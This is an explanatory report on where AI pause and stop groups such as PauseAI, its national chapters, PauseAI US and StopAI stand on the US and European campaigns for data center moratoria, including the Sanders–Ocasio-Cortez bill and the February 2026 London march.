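# Where Pause and Stop AI Groups Stand on Opposition to Data Centers

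## Two campaigns: halting AI development and halting data centers

Pause groups and stop groups are advocacy organizations that want governments to halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Pause groups, such as PauseAI, want companies to stop training more powerful systems until they can build them safely. Stop groups, such as StopAI, want an outright ban on developing AI that equals or surpasses humans. Both mainly worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future.

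A separate and much larger movement in the United States wants to stop the construction of data centers, the warehouse-like buildings full of computers that run AI systems and much of the rest of the internet. Most of its complaints are about electricity bills, water, noise, land and local control. In March 2026, two members of Congress combined the warnings about AI and the complaints about data centers in a single bill. Since then, organizations that work on AI risk have had to decide what to do about the data center fights, and they have made different choices.

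### What a pause would limit and what a moratorium would limit

Companies train an AI model by running vast amounts of text, images and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, which the field calls compute, and the same building can often house either. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time, which generally take the most compute to train.

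Supporters of an AI pause want to halt the training of systems more powerful than today's, usually through an international agreement. The best-known early proposal is the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, later joined a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. This is closer to what stop groups want, although it would allow the ban to end once those conditions were met. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, quotes both documents in the opening findings of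 the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approving or building new data centers in a town, a state or the whole country. It restricts construction, while an AI pause restricts training, so either could exist without the other. Under a county moratorium, a company can still train its next model in its existing data centers or build a new data center in the next county. Under an AI pause, a developer could still build a data center to serve existing models, store photographs or mine cryptocurrency, and the neighbors would get the same noise and demand on the grid.

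The two measures would also be carried out differently. A town council can pass a data center moratorium in one evening using its existing powers over land use, whereas a pause on training requires someone to check what computers are doing inside existing data centers in several countries at once.

### The opposition to data centers

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reported in May that 71% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their area. Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed, 23% were somewhat opposed, and 27% were in favor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The survey, conducted in early March, also found that far fewer people objected to a nuclear power plant nearby. Gallup warned that politicians who favor local data centers were probably taking a risk.

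*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between mid-June and mid-July opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Gallup's figure from around the same month as the earlier Annenberg survey was 71%, and a gap that wide is probably due to differences in wording or answer options. (Only 2% had no opinion in Gallup's figures.) For pause groups, the more interesting result is that support for regulating AI did not rise along with opposition to data centers. In both Annenberg surveys, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

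Water and electricity consumption were the top reasons opponents gave Gallup, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Gallup poll finds strong opposition to local data centers* (2026). Money is also a constant concern at the local level, because a large data center may need new power lines and generating plants, and residents suspect that the utility will recover the cost from everybody's bills. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," resident Lorraine McAvoy told local media, as quoted in Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, adds complaints about noise, tax breaks, and nondisclosure agreements that keep a project's terms from nearby residents.

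Data Center Watch tracks political risk to American data center projects and sells detailed reports on it. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. According to Fortune, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, across 49 states. Disruption fell in the second quarter to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

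"Blocked or delayed" covers both projects that developers abandon for good and projects that lose a few months to a hearing. The totals are good evidence that local opposition has become a serious obstacle to building data centers, but much weaker evidence of how much computing capacity will never be built.

### The national coalition and the July protests

Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, has done much to turn these local fights into a national campaign. In 2025 it asked Congress for a national moratorium, with the support of more than 230 organizations. On June 11, 2026 it sent a second letter, this time from more than 520 organizations in 48 states, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), though the headline says 47. The signers include Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Americans for Financial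 Reform and Good Jobs First. They want a halt to the approval and construction of new "hyperscale" data centers, the industry's term for the largest class.

The letter's published passage begins with energy demand, fossil fuel pollution, water and electricity prices. AI itself comes up only at the end, as a cause of lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. Extinction and loss of control over AI do not come up in the passage or in the statements from eight organizations that Food & Water Watch printed below it, but cryptocurrency does. These groups object to a data center that mines bitcoin as much as to one that trains a frontier model, whereas a pause group has no particular reason to care about the bitcoin mine.

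The Stop Data Centers Coalition started on the same day. Its slogan is "No New Data Centers!", and despite the resemblance of the names its demand is a different one from StopAI's. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) lists a coordinating committee of eight:

- Citizens Action Coalition, from Indiana
- Food & Water Watch
- GreenLatinos
- MediaJustice
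- North Carolina Environmental Justice Network
- Our Revolution
- Pennsylvania Physicians for Social Responsibility
- Third Act

None of them is a pause group, a stop group or an AI safety organization. Several had already won local fights. The Indiana group had, according to the coalition, helped communities stop at least a dozen proposed data centers, and the North Carolina network and its partners had helped pass at least 17 local moratoria. The members differ on what they want from a halt. Third Act asks for time "to get it right", while Emily Wurth, the organizing director of Food & Water Watch, wants the country to consider whether the industry can operate responsibly at all.

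Street protests have had their own organization, Humans First, which held a day of protests on July 18, 2026. Its organizer, who had the most reason to want a high count, reported 142 protests. The figure does not include attendance.

### Moratoria in towns and states

Local governments have acted fastest, some before any developer had applied. Harpersville, Alabama adopted a six-month moratorium in August 2026 after companies approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas halted data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply and was not responding to a specific project. Santa Fe County, New Mexico paused construction for 18 months while officials wrote land-use and environmental rules. Data Center Watch counted 17 data center measures that advanced toward the ballot in the 2026 election cycle, but found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides who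 wins.

Lawmakers from both parties had proposed moratoria on new data centers in 14 states by the end of March, according to Data Center Watch. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S* (2026), the bill would have barred until 2027 any new data center that needs 20 megawatts or more, and created a council to study data centers' effect on the grid and on electricity prices.

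New York's legislature followed in early June with the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop new permits for one year for data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts. The bill would also require environmental impact assessments, separate rate classes for electricity and water, and labor protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. None of these provisions restricts what AI models the data centers may train.

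Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill that summer. On July 14 she issued an executive order instead, which made New York the first state with a moratorium in force. The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year, but only for data centers that use or can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026). The legislature's bill would also halt a 30-megawatt project, which the order does not cover.

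Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports mixed reactions to the order. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group thought it fell halfway between what the technology industry wanted and what the governor's constituents wanted. Mark McManus, the president of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, complained that it "kills good-paying union jobs". Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch welcomed it and hoped for a pause closer to the three years his group had first proposed.

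The legislature's bill remained pending alongside the order. Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, noted in September that the governor often leaves controversial bills until late in the year. On December 2 the bill was still on its way to her desk, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, and supporters were still rallying for it.

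Most of the country's data centers are outside New York. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, according to industry figures in Inside Climate News. But by May 2026, data center developers had asked New York's grid operator for nearly 12 gigawatts of connections, as Linklaters noted, which is more than Virginia's entire operating market. Developers often ask for more than they build, so the order's effect on capacity is hard to estimate.

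### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The federal bill comes closest to joining the two campaigns. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on March 25, 2026, as S. 4214, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York. Its findings resemble the arguments of pause groups. They include the 2023 letter, the call to prohibit superintelligence, Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too.

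The operative part of the U.S. Senate bill would prohibit anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center from the day of enactment. A site counts as an AI data center if it serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", but the bill sets no threshold for this. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. This second test depends only on hardware, so it could cover a powerful data center that does no AI work.

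Training stays legal. A company could train as large a model as it liked on the machines it already had. But the ban on upgrades goes further than the halts on new facilities in Maine and New York, because it would presumably stop companies from refilling old buildings with large numbers of newer chips. (The bill has no definition of "upgrading", so a court might have to decide where repair ends.)

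The moratorium lasts until Congress enacts one or more laws that both meet a list of requirements and expressly end it.

| What the later laws must ensure | Main concern |
| --- | --- |
| Federal review and approval of AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" | AI safety, along with consumer protection and civil rights |
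| Policies to prevent job losses due to AI | Jobs |
| A share for the American people in the wealth that AI companies generate | Economic distribution |
| No increase in consumers' utility or electricity bills from new data centers | Bills |
| No worsening of climate change and no harm to the environment | Environment |
| Power for affected communities to approve or reject a data center | Local control |
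| No government subsidy | Public money |
| Union jobs with strong labor standards | Jobs |

One requirement in eight deals with AI safety, and the sentence that states it also covers other aims. It is still demanding, because a federal agency would have to approve AI products before they reached the public, much as regulators approve drugs. The problem for a pause group is that the requirement covers only products that are "released". A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without review, and pause groups want to stop the training itself.

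The reporting rules have the same focus. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly figures, backed by subpoenas and inspections, on each AI data center's water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and subsidies. The reports would not have to include how much compute a site uses for training or what anyone trains there, which an agency would need to know to enforce an AI pause.

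The export section addresses a standard objection to a national halt, that the work would move abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Since the United States itself has no such laws yet, the ban would probably cover most of the world on the first day. It would put pressure on other governments to adopt similar rules, but that falls short of the international agreement pause groups usually ask for.

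The sponsors describe their bill in two ways. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a temporary ban on building and expanding data centers until Congress deals with AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. Her description is more accurate, because the bill halts construction but puts no limit on training. Sanders's description is a claim about how that halt would affect AI development.

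The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House companion in late June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a story that WRTV ran as *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. So far, outside organizations that take a position on the Act have mostly been showing what they believe and whom they side with.

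### Four kinds of stance

An organization that works on AI risk can endorse a data center moratorium, work with the people campaigning for one, stay silent, or decline to support one.

A group endorses a measure only if it supports the measure in its own name. A statement on its website, its signature on a letter to Congress, or testimony from its representative is enough. A member's social media post is evidence of that member's own views, as is anything a founder or employee writes in a personal capacity, however prominent they are.

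A group acts jointly with data center opponents when it works with them on something, such as organizing a rally or serving on a coalition's committee. The evidence is the group's name on the announcement, or a news report that identifies it as a partner. A few PauseAI members at a county hearing would count only if PauseAI had sent them. Joint action does not imply endorsement, since two groups can hold a march against AI companies together and still disagree about whether a particular data center should be built.

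Silence is the hardest of the four to establish, because researchers can miss a position stated in a podcast or newsletter. It is also easy to over-interpret. An organization that has published nothing about data centers may have no view, its staff may disagree, or it may be withholding its view to avoid losing allies.

An organization therefore counts as declining only if it, or someone with authority to speak for it, states that it will not support or join the campaign. Its reasons also matter, because a group that considers moratoria useless against AI risk has a different disagreement from one that likes the policy but worries about being associated with its other supporters. A stance applies to a particular measure at a particular time, so an organization that declined to back a county moratorium over water could still endorse the Sanders bill for its review of AI products.

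## PauseAI and its national chapters

PauseAI is an international pause group that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord. A handful of people came to its first protest that May. Three years later it had paid staff, a chief executive named Maxime Fournes, and a presence in more than 15 countries, including the UK, Germany, France, Australia, Czechia, Spain and Romania. It had done this on less than $600,000. PauseAI US has its own leaders and approach.

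Neither PauseAI's global body nor any national chapter outside the United States appears to have endorsed a data center moratorium or refused to support one. PauseAI UK did organize a march with a group that supports protests against data centers, and PauseAI Australia has a set approach for when the subject comes up.

PauseAI's national chapters form a federation, and each adopts the same mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters may add to these but not contradict them. The global body owns the name and can withdraw a chapter's license to use it. Chapters make most other decisions themselves, so a chapter could probably object to a local data center without asking permission, as long as it did not present this as PauseAI's main cause.

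PauseAI has a small staff and little money. In June 2026 its leaders said their funds would run out in October, and then that a new donation should add about two months. PauseAI UK costs around £100,000 a year to run and had to start raising that money itself in the summer. An organization this small leaves many subjects unaddressed, and its silence on a subject may reflect a lack of time as much as a decision.

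### How the proposed pause would work

In an October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) says it would like the United States, or even just California, to halt the training of more powerful AI, which any country could do on its own. But it expects no country or company to hold back for long while its rivals continue. It therefore wants governments to negotiate a treaty at a summit and every member state of the United Nations to sign it.

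The treaty would create an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before releasing a model and before training any model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

A stricter rule would apply to general systems more powerful than GPT-4, which developers could train only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI puts a model in this class if it meets any one of three tests:

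- it has more than a trillion parameters
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4

If nobody ever works out how to control such systems, the halt becomes permanent. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, are exempt.

The best models have since far surpassed GPT-4, and the February 2025 version of PauseAI (2025) no longer names that model in its opening demand, which is for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all existing AI would remain legal. The data centers that run it could therefore keep operating.

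In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI suggests catching anyone who trains a forbidden model by tracking specialized chips, monitoring energy use, following financial transactions, rewarding whistleblowers, and inspecting AI developers, chip factories and data centers. The proposal mentions data centers only as places to inspect, and PauseAI gives no view in it on how many there should be or where.

The plan depends heavily on how few companies can make advanced chips. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* calls the Dutch company ASML "a fundamental choke point in the AI chip supply chain" because it builds the machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. ASML's Chinese competitor SMEE is generations behind and cannot build such machines. PauseAI argues that in some respects the pause button already exists, since the Dutch government requires permits to export ASML's machines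 and ASML can disable them remotely.

PauseAI (2025) applied this argument at a protest in Amsterdam in December 2025, where it demanded that the Dutch government let ASML supply only customers that commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept checks by an independent commission, and require the same of their own business customers. A chipmaker that bought an ASML machine would have to impose these terms on the companies that order its chips, and those companies would have to impose them on whoever bought the chips for a data center. The terms could eventually cover most new data centers full of advanced AI chips, in any country.

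PauseAI therefore agrees with data center opponents that AI depends on physical equipment that governments can restrict. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, makes the same case at length and proposes preventing dangerous training runs by restricting access to compute. PauseAI and data center opponents disagree about where to apply the restriction. A planning authority rules on one site at a time, so campaigners who wanted to limit the world's supply of compute through planning decisions would have to win in a great many places, whereas a rule on chipmaking equipment needs the agreement of only a few governments.

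PauseAI has chosen to lobby those few governments, though they are much harder to persuade than a town council. In a list of requests for policymakers, Fournes asked Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and Andy Burnham to announce that the UK would convene a summit on such a treaty. He asked other governments to act within their own borders and press Washington to join. He did not mention councils or planning committees.

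### What PauseAI has published about data centers

PauseAI's 2024 proposal also lists two measures that would slow AI development without a treaty: banning the training of AI on copyrighted material, and holding developers liable for crimes that people commit using their models. For the longer term, PauseAI suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on advances in computer hardware. The proposal does not include a data center moratorium, though one would fit with these measures. The omission may only mean that nobody had thought of it, since the proposal came before Food & Water Watch first asked Congress for a national moratorium.

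The *FAQ* covers many topics, including China, the motives of AI companies and whether a pause could backfire, but it does not mention data centers, water or electricity. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes the goal as a global halt to frontier AI development until it is safe and under democratic control.

The leaders came closest to addressing the subject in June 2026, in a long appeal for funding. They warned that parts of the AI industry were trying to portray local opponents of data centers as saboteurs or foreign agents, but did not say whether the opponents were right. They argued that a group like theirs, which wants to look mainstream to politicians, would lose credibility if people saw its members as rebels. They also said they would avoid association with general anti-AI sentiment, partly because they feared outsiders could pull the movement away from its purpose.

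This is a reason for caution around the data center campaign, but it is far from a refusal to support it. The same leaders called the pause an instrument and said they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. That leaves room for them to support a data center moratorium, though presumably only if they believed it reduced the risk from frontier AI. They have not said whether they do.

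### The London march

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI UK and several other groups marched through the King's Cross area of London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The march is the clearest case of a PauseAI chapter outside the United States joining with people who oppose data centers.

The main partner was Pull the Plug, then a few months old. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to *Scream if you want to move slower!*, the AI news site Transformer's report on the day. Pull the Plug concentrates on the harm AI is already doing and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would decide how companies may develop AI. The coalition also included Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies more generally, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *March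 Against the Machines* (2026) lists another organizer, Mad Youth Organise.

PauseAI UK considers the march a success in bringing together two camps that have often been hostile to each other, one worried about future catastrophe and the other about present harm. Lurken told Transformer that both camps had good points and needed each other to have an impact. Outside Google DeepMind's headquarters, Fournes told the crowd that the groups did not agree on everything but had all decided that AI should slow down.

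The same weekend, the environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated protests around the country against data centers under the slogan "Stop Dirty Data Centres". Campaigners gathered outside the energy ministry in London, held a flash mob in the Buckinghamshire village of Iver, and protested against a proposed 600-megawatt data center at North Ockenden, on the edge of London. In Potters Bar they talked to residents who had come to a developer's consultation event. Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026) includes the King's Cross march among these events.

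Global Action Plan lists twelve organizations as supporters of the days of action, including Pull the Plug but not PauseAI. There is no sign that PauseAI UK supported the charity's protests. The march's organizers told Transformer that they had Global Action Plan's support. PauseAI UK worked on the march with Pull the Plug, one of its two main organizers and an opponent of data centers, but the march was about something else.

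Participants described the march's purpose in different ways. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) said the marchers were demanding that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step toward binding international regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle, and PauseAI wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to follow. PauseAI also criticized the British government for passing no new AI law, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the chance of human extinction. The release did not mention data centers, water or energy.

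| Account | Attendance | Purpose of the march |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | More than 300 | Heads of AI companies should publicly back a pause in developing advanced AI |
| Transformer | About 300 at the peak; 500 for the whole day by Pull the Plug's count | Several, united by a call to slow down |
| Global Action Plan | "Hundreds" | The government should fund citizens' assemblies on AI |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | "Thousands" | A pause long enough for people to decide together what to build |

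The first two attendance figures are compatible, because Pull the Plug's 500 includes the indoor assembly after the march and people who came for only part of the day. The figure of "thousands" is not credible, because the organizers themselves claimed a few hundred. Even 300 was far more than the few dozen people who came to PauseAI UK's protest the previous summer.

Transformer's reporter found that the environment was one of the most prominent subjects at the march, and that marchers frequently brought up data centers and water use. Others had come because AI companies copy artists' work, or because they distrusted large technology companies in general. One speaker, a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple, barely mentioned AI.

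The Extinction Rebellion volunteer who wrote the group's account recalls a passerby asking about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but those seemed hard to explain to a stranger, so she began with data centers and their use of energy and cooling water. PauseAI's own argument is surely even harder to explain in the street, since it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The exchange suggests why data centers came up so often at a march whose official demand was unrelated to them.

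Global Action Plan and PauseAI also meant different things by "pause" that weekend. Global Action Plan wants to pause construction of new AI data centers until the government has a framework for how many the country needs and how much environmental harm is acceptable, and until the industry openly reports its power and water use. PauseAI wants to pause AI training. Someone chanting for a pause at King's Cross could sincerely have meant only the pause on construction.

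### Criticism of the march

A marcher who was glad that PauseAI existed, and was thinking of donating, later complained that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning extinction. The marcher supported marching with other groups and expected their speakers to talk about other things, but thought PauseAI's speaker should have talked about PauseAI's own subject. The marcher had noticed a similar omission in PauseAI's campaigns to contact members of the British parliament.

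Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk. Both accounts may be right, because more than one person from PauseAI spoke. Irina Tavera, its organizing director, talked about autonomous weapons and compared AI to the early nuclear age. Another attendee, the blogger sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, objecting that the speakers and organizers had used too much "doomer" rhetoric about superhuman AI, which the blogger considered hype for the technology.

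When a critic complained to PauseAI Australia about the lack of attention to extinction, someone there replied that they had asked a colleague to bring it up at the federation's international meetings. They at least treated the complaint as worth discussing, but their reply doesn't establish what the speaker in London said or should have said.

Accounts of the assembly that closed the day also differ. PauseAI's leaders have claimed that people who had come because of current harms ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. The marcher who criticized the speech was in the room and does not remember that happening. People sat at tables of about eight and shared their worries, then one person from each table read out a list, and at the end somebody combined the lists. The combined list included extinction, but the marcher thought this was only because some of those present had believed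 in the danger before they came. The organizing groups had settled on the demand for a pause before the march began.

The other accounts fit the marcher's version better. Global Action Plan reported that participants reflected on AI and imagined better ways to use technology, while Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer described a conversation about fears, hopes and safeguards. Neither mentioned an agreement on a pause. The volunteer would have had good reason to mention one, because the whole article presents the march as a call for a pause.

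This matters because PauseAI hopes to turn general unease about AI into support for one specific demand. If an afternoon's discussion had persuaded people worried about data centers or copyright to support a halt on frontier training, that would be some evidence that marching with them works, but a discussion where people list their separate concerns doesn't show this.

### A single issue, and how to return to it

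PauseAI UK focuses on the risks of human-level and superhuman AI and leaves present harms to other groups. It tries to stay nonpartisan by campaigning on a single issue, and it thinks its name helps it resist the temptation to water down its demand for a pause.

PauseAI allows itself some flexibility in which dangers of AI it discusses. It treats lost jobs, autonomous weapons and extinction as stages that society moves through as AI becomes more powerful, and expects that someone worried about an early stage can come to worry about the last. This may explain why one speech leaves out extinction. Data centers fit this view awkwardly, because a building's water use does not lead to losing control of AI in the way that handing more jobs and weapons to machines might.

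The chapter's other activities follow the same pattern. In an open letter to Hassabis that more than 60 British politicians signed, it accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. It helped organize a parliamentary debate on AI safety, then worked on amending a cybersecurity bill so that new kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack would be reported to the government's AI Security Institute. It has also begun campaigning for a law that would make developers liable for harm their AI causes.

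The liability campaign shows that PauseAI UK will push for measures far short of a pause if it thinks they make AI safer or increase its own influence. A data center moratorium could qualify on either ground, but the chapter's campaigns do not include one, and none of its listed achievements involved a planning application.

A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a math teacher who began contacting politicians in early 2025, estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. The director sees a real danger that PauseAI could become just an anti-AI group, so the chapter keeps extinction at the center of what it tells politicians and journalists. When someone in a meeting raises another subject, such as the construction and operation of data centers, members try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation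 back to extinction.

This is one director's description of how the chapter tries to behave, and the chapter has not published it as a policy. It is still the most direct account from any chapter outside the United States of what to do about data centers. A member who follows it would not tell a politician that a proposed data center is harmless, or ask for help blocking it. The practice is presumably harder to maintain among volunteers than with politicians, if half the volunteers joined for other reasons.

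The German chapter has had an obvious opportunity to take up the issue. It has a lobbyist in Berlin and works closely with ControlAI, which also campaigns on extinction risk. In November 2026 the German parliament was preparing to vote on relaxing energy-efficiency rules, including those for data centers. The digital rights group AlgorithmWatch had collected more than 160,000 signatures against the government's proposals (Turki 2026, *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend*). PauseAI Germany does not appear in her report. Its leaders have instead talked about the new national AI security institute, which they think they could help make more useful for a future pause.

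### The European protests of November 2026

On November 6 and 7, 2026, a coalition of more than 100 groups held protests against data centers in about a dozen European cities. The coalition took its slogan, Stop Dirty Data Centres, from the British protests in February, and wanted an immediate moratorium on large data centers across Europe. Its call to action (Stop Dirty Data Centres, 2026) gives nine sets of reasons, which range from noise, housing shortages and energy bills to surveillance, military use and the mental health of young people. The reasons include criticism of AI, mainly over job losses and chatbots, but do not include extinction or loss of control over AI.

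In Amsterdam, hundreds of protesters broke into the grounds where Microsoft is building a data center, and some climbed onto the roof. Police arrested up to 200, according to *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026). Some protesters carried signs opposing AI itself, such as "Don't feed AI!". Geef Tegengas, a Dutch group that campaigns against fossil fuels and militarization through disruption, organized the protest. In Berlin the next day, more than 130 people attended a conference for opponents of data centers, where groups that use blockades and sabotage exchanged experience with groups that work through local council meetings.

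Neither of Turki's reports mentions a PauseAI chapter. This is weak evidence that they stayed away, because more than 100 groups were involved and a journalist could easily have missed a small chapter or a few of its members. But PauseAI would have had reasons to stay away, since it treats nonviolence as a fixed principle and worries about any link with illegal acts. Its leaders say they will not ally with groups they expect to encourage violence or use tactics that would damage PauseAI's long-term aims. They have not said whether occupying a building site would rule out an alliance.

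PauseAI had held its own protest in Amsterdam eleven months earlier, also over the equipment that AI runs on. It demanded conditions on ASML's sales that would still let a company build a data center if everyone in the supply chain had agreed not to develop superintelligence. The protesters on Microsoft's roof wanted construction to stop regardless of what Microsoft planned to compute there.

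## PauseAI US and StopAI

PauseAI US has come closer to supporting a data center moratorium than any PauseAI chapter abroad. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, said in March 2026 that the Sanders bill could be a good stopgap. But PauseAI US does not appear to have endorsed that bill or any state moratorium in its own name. StopAI, which protests at AI companies' offices in San Francisco, does not appear to have taken a position on data centers or protested at one.

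Elmore runs PauseAI US from Berkeley, California. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on animal welfare at a think tank, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. By March 2026 her organization had 35 local groups. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to it that May for raising public awareness and involving communities. (The institute is the nonprofit that published the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter.)

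### Elmore on the Sanders bill

Elmore made her comments on the bill in WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), a radio interview that the public broadcaster in Rochester, New York, aired six days after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill. The host, Evan Dawson, raised the subject by asking whether stopping data centers was perhaps a good idea that dealt with only a small part of the problem. Elmore replied that it was a form of hardware control, which she called "a very promising way to pause frontier capabilities". She said a halt in the United States alone was limited: "it's not a total solution, but it could be a good stopgap measure".

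ChatGPT's release in 2022 alarmed her, particularly because, as she understood it, OpenAI had got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by putting more compute into the same process. Each new generation needs much more compute than the last, so the companies are building enormous data centers. Many of the sites that will produce the next generation are in the United States. She argued that if construction there stopped, AI would stop advancing long enough for the government to catch up.

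She thinks the government needs that time because lawmakers usually ban something only after someone has proved it harmful. Elmore supports laws against particular harms, such as harmful conversations between chatbots and minors, but doubts they can keep pace with systems whose abilities are growing in every direction. No existing law lets the government tell the companies to wait, so she sees value in anything that would put "some kind of wrench" in the machine.

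Elmore probably expects too much of the bill when she talks of no further progress, since companies could still train new models in their existing data centers. But her case for the bill as a stopgap only requires it to slow progress.

She also had a reservation about the bill's purpose. She said the world needs "hardware control that we're doing on purpose because the entire world agrees" that AI should not advance until people can control it and predict what it will do. The Sanders bill would restrict hardware in one country, and mostly for other reasons. Elmore did not mention electricity bills, water or noise in the interview. She may well sympathize with those complaints, but they were not her reasons for liking the bill.

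Elmore's conditions for ending a halt are also much stricter than the bill's. She wants scientific consensus that the next step is safe, and democratic agreement to accept whatever risk remains. As an example of the certainty she wants, she cited an experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that some people feared might create a black hole. She recalled that physicists got the estimated probability down to around one in 10^26. No one can currently give a figure close to that for a new AI model. Congress could pass every law on the bill's list, allowing construction to resume, long before Elmore thought it safe to train a more powerful model.

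Her comments carry more weight than a member's post because she was speaking as executive director, but they aren't an endorsement. She said the moratorium "could be" a good measure. When she later told listeners what they could do about AI, she suggested signing PauseAI US's petition, meeting with representatives, coming to demonstrations and starting a local group, but she didn't suggest asking representatives to vote for the moratorium.

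### Hardware control and the treaty

Elmore told WXXI that there are many ways to achieve a pause, including denying companies the resources they need. PauseAI US suggests that governments do this as part of an international treaty, by limiting the production of advanced chips and tracking those that already exist. Elmore considers this feasible because at almost every step of the supply chain only one company can do the work. She said that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90% of the chips and that Nvidia controls most of the ones AI companies buy.

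This is close to PauseAI's argument about ASML, but Elmore puts more emphasis on the data centers themselves. A big training run needs so many chips that the building and its heat are visible from space. She said a football field looks like a little dot next to the data center in a picture of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. She used this to answer the worry that a criminal could ignore a treaty and build superintelligence in secret. By her argument, large data centers are useful to a treaty because inspectors can find them. A construction moratorium would have the separate benefit of limiting how many there are.

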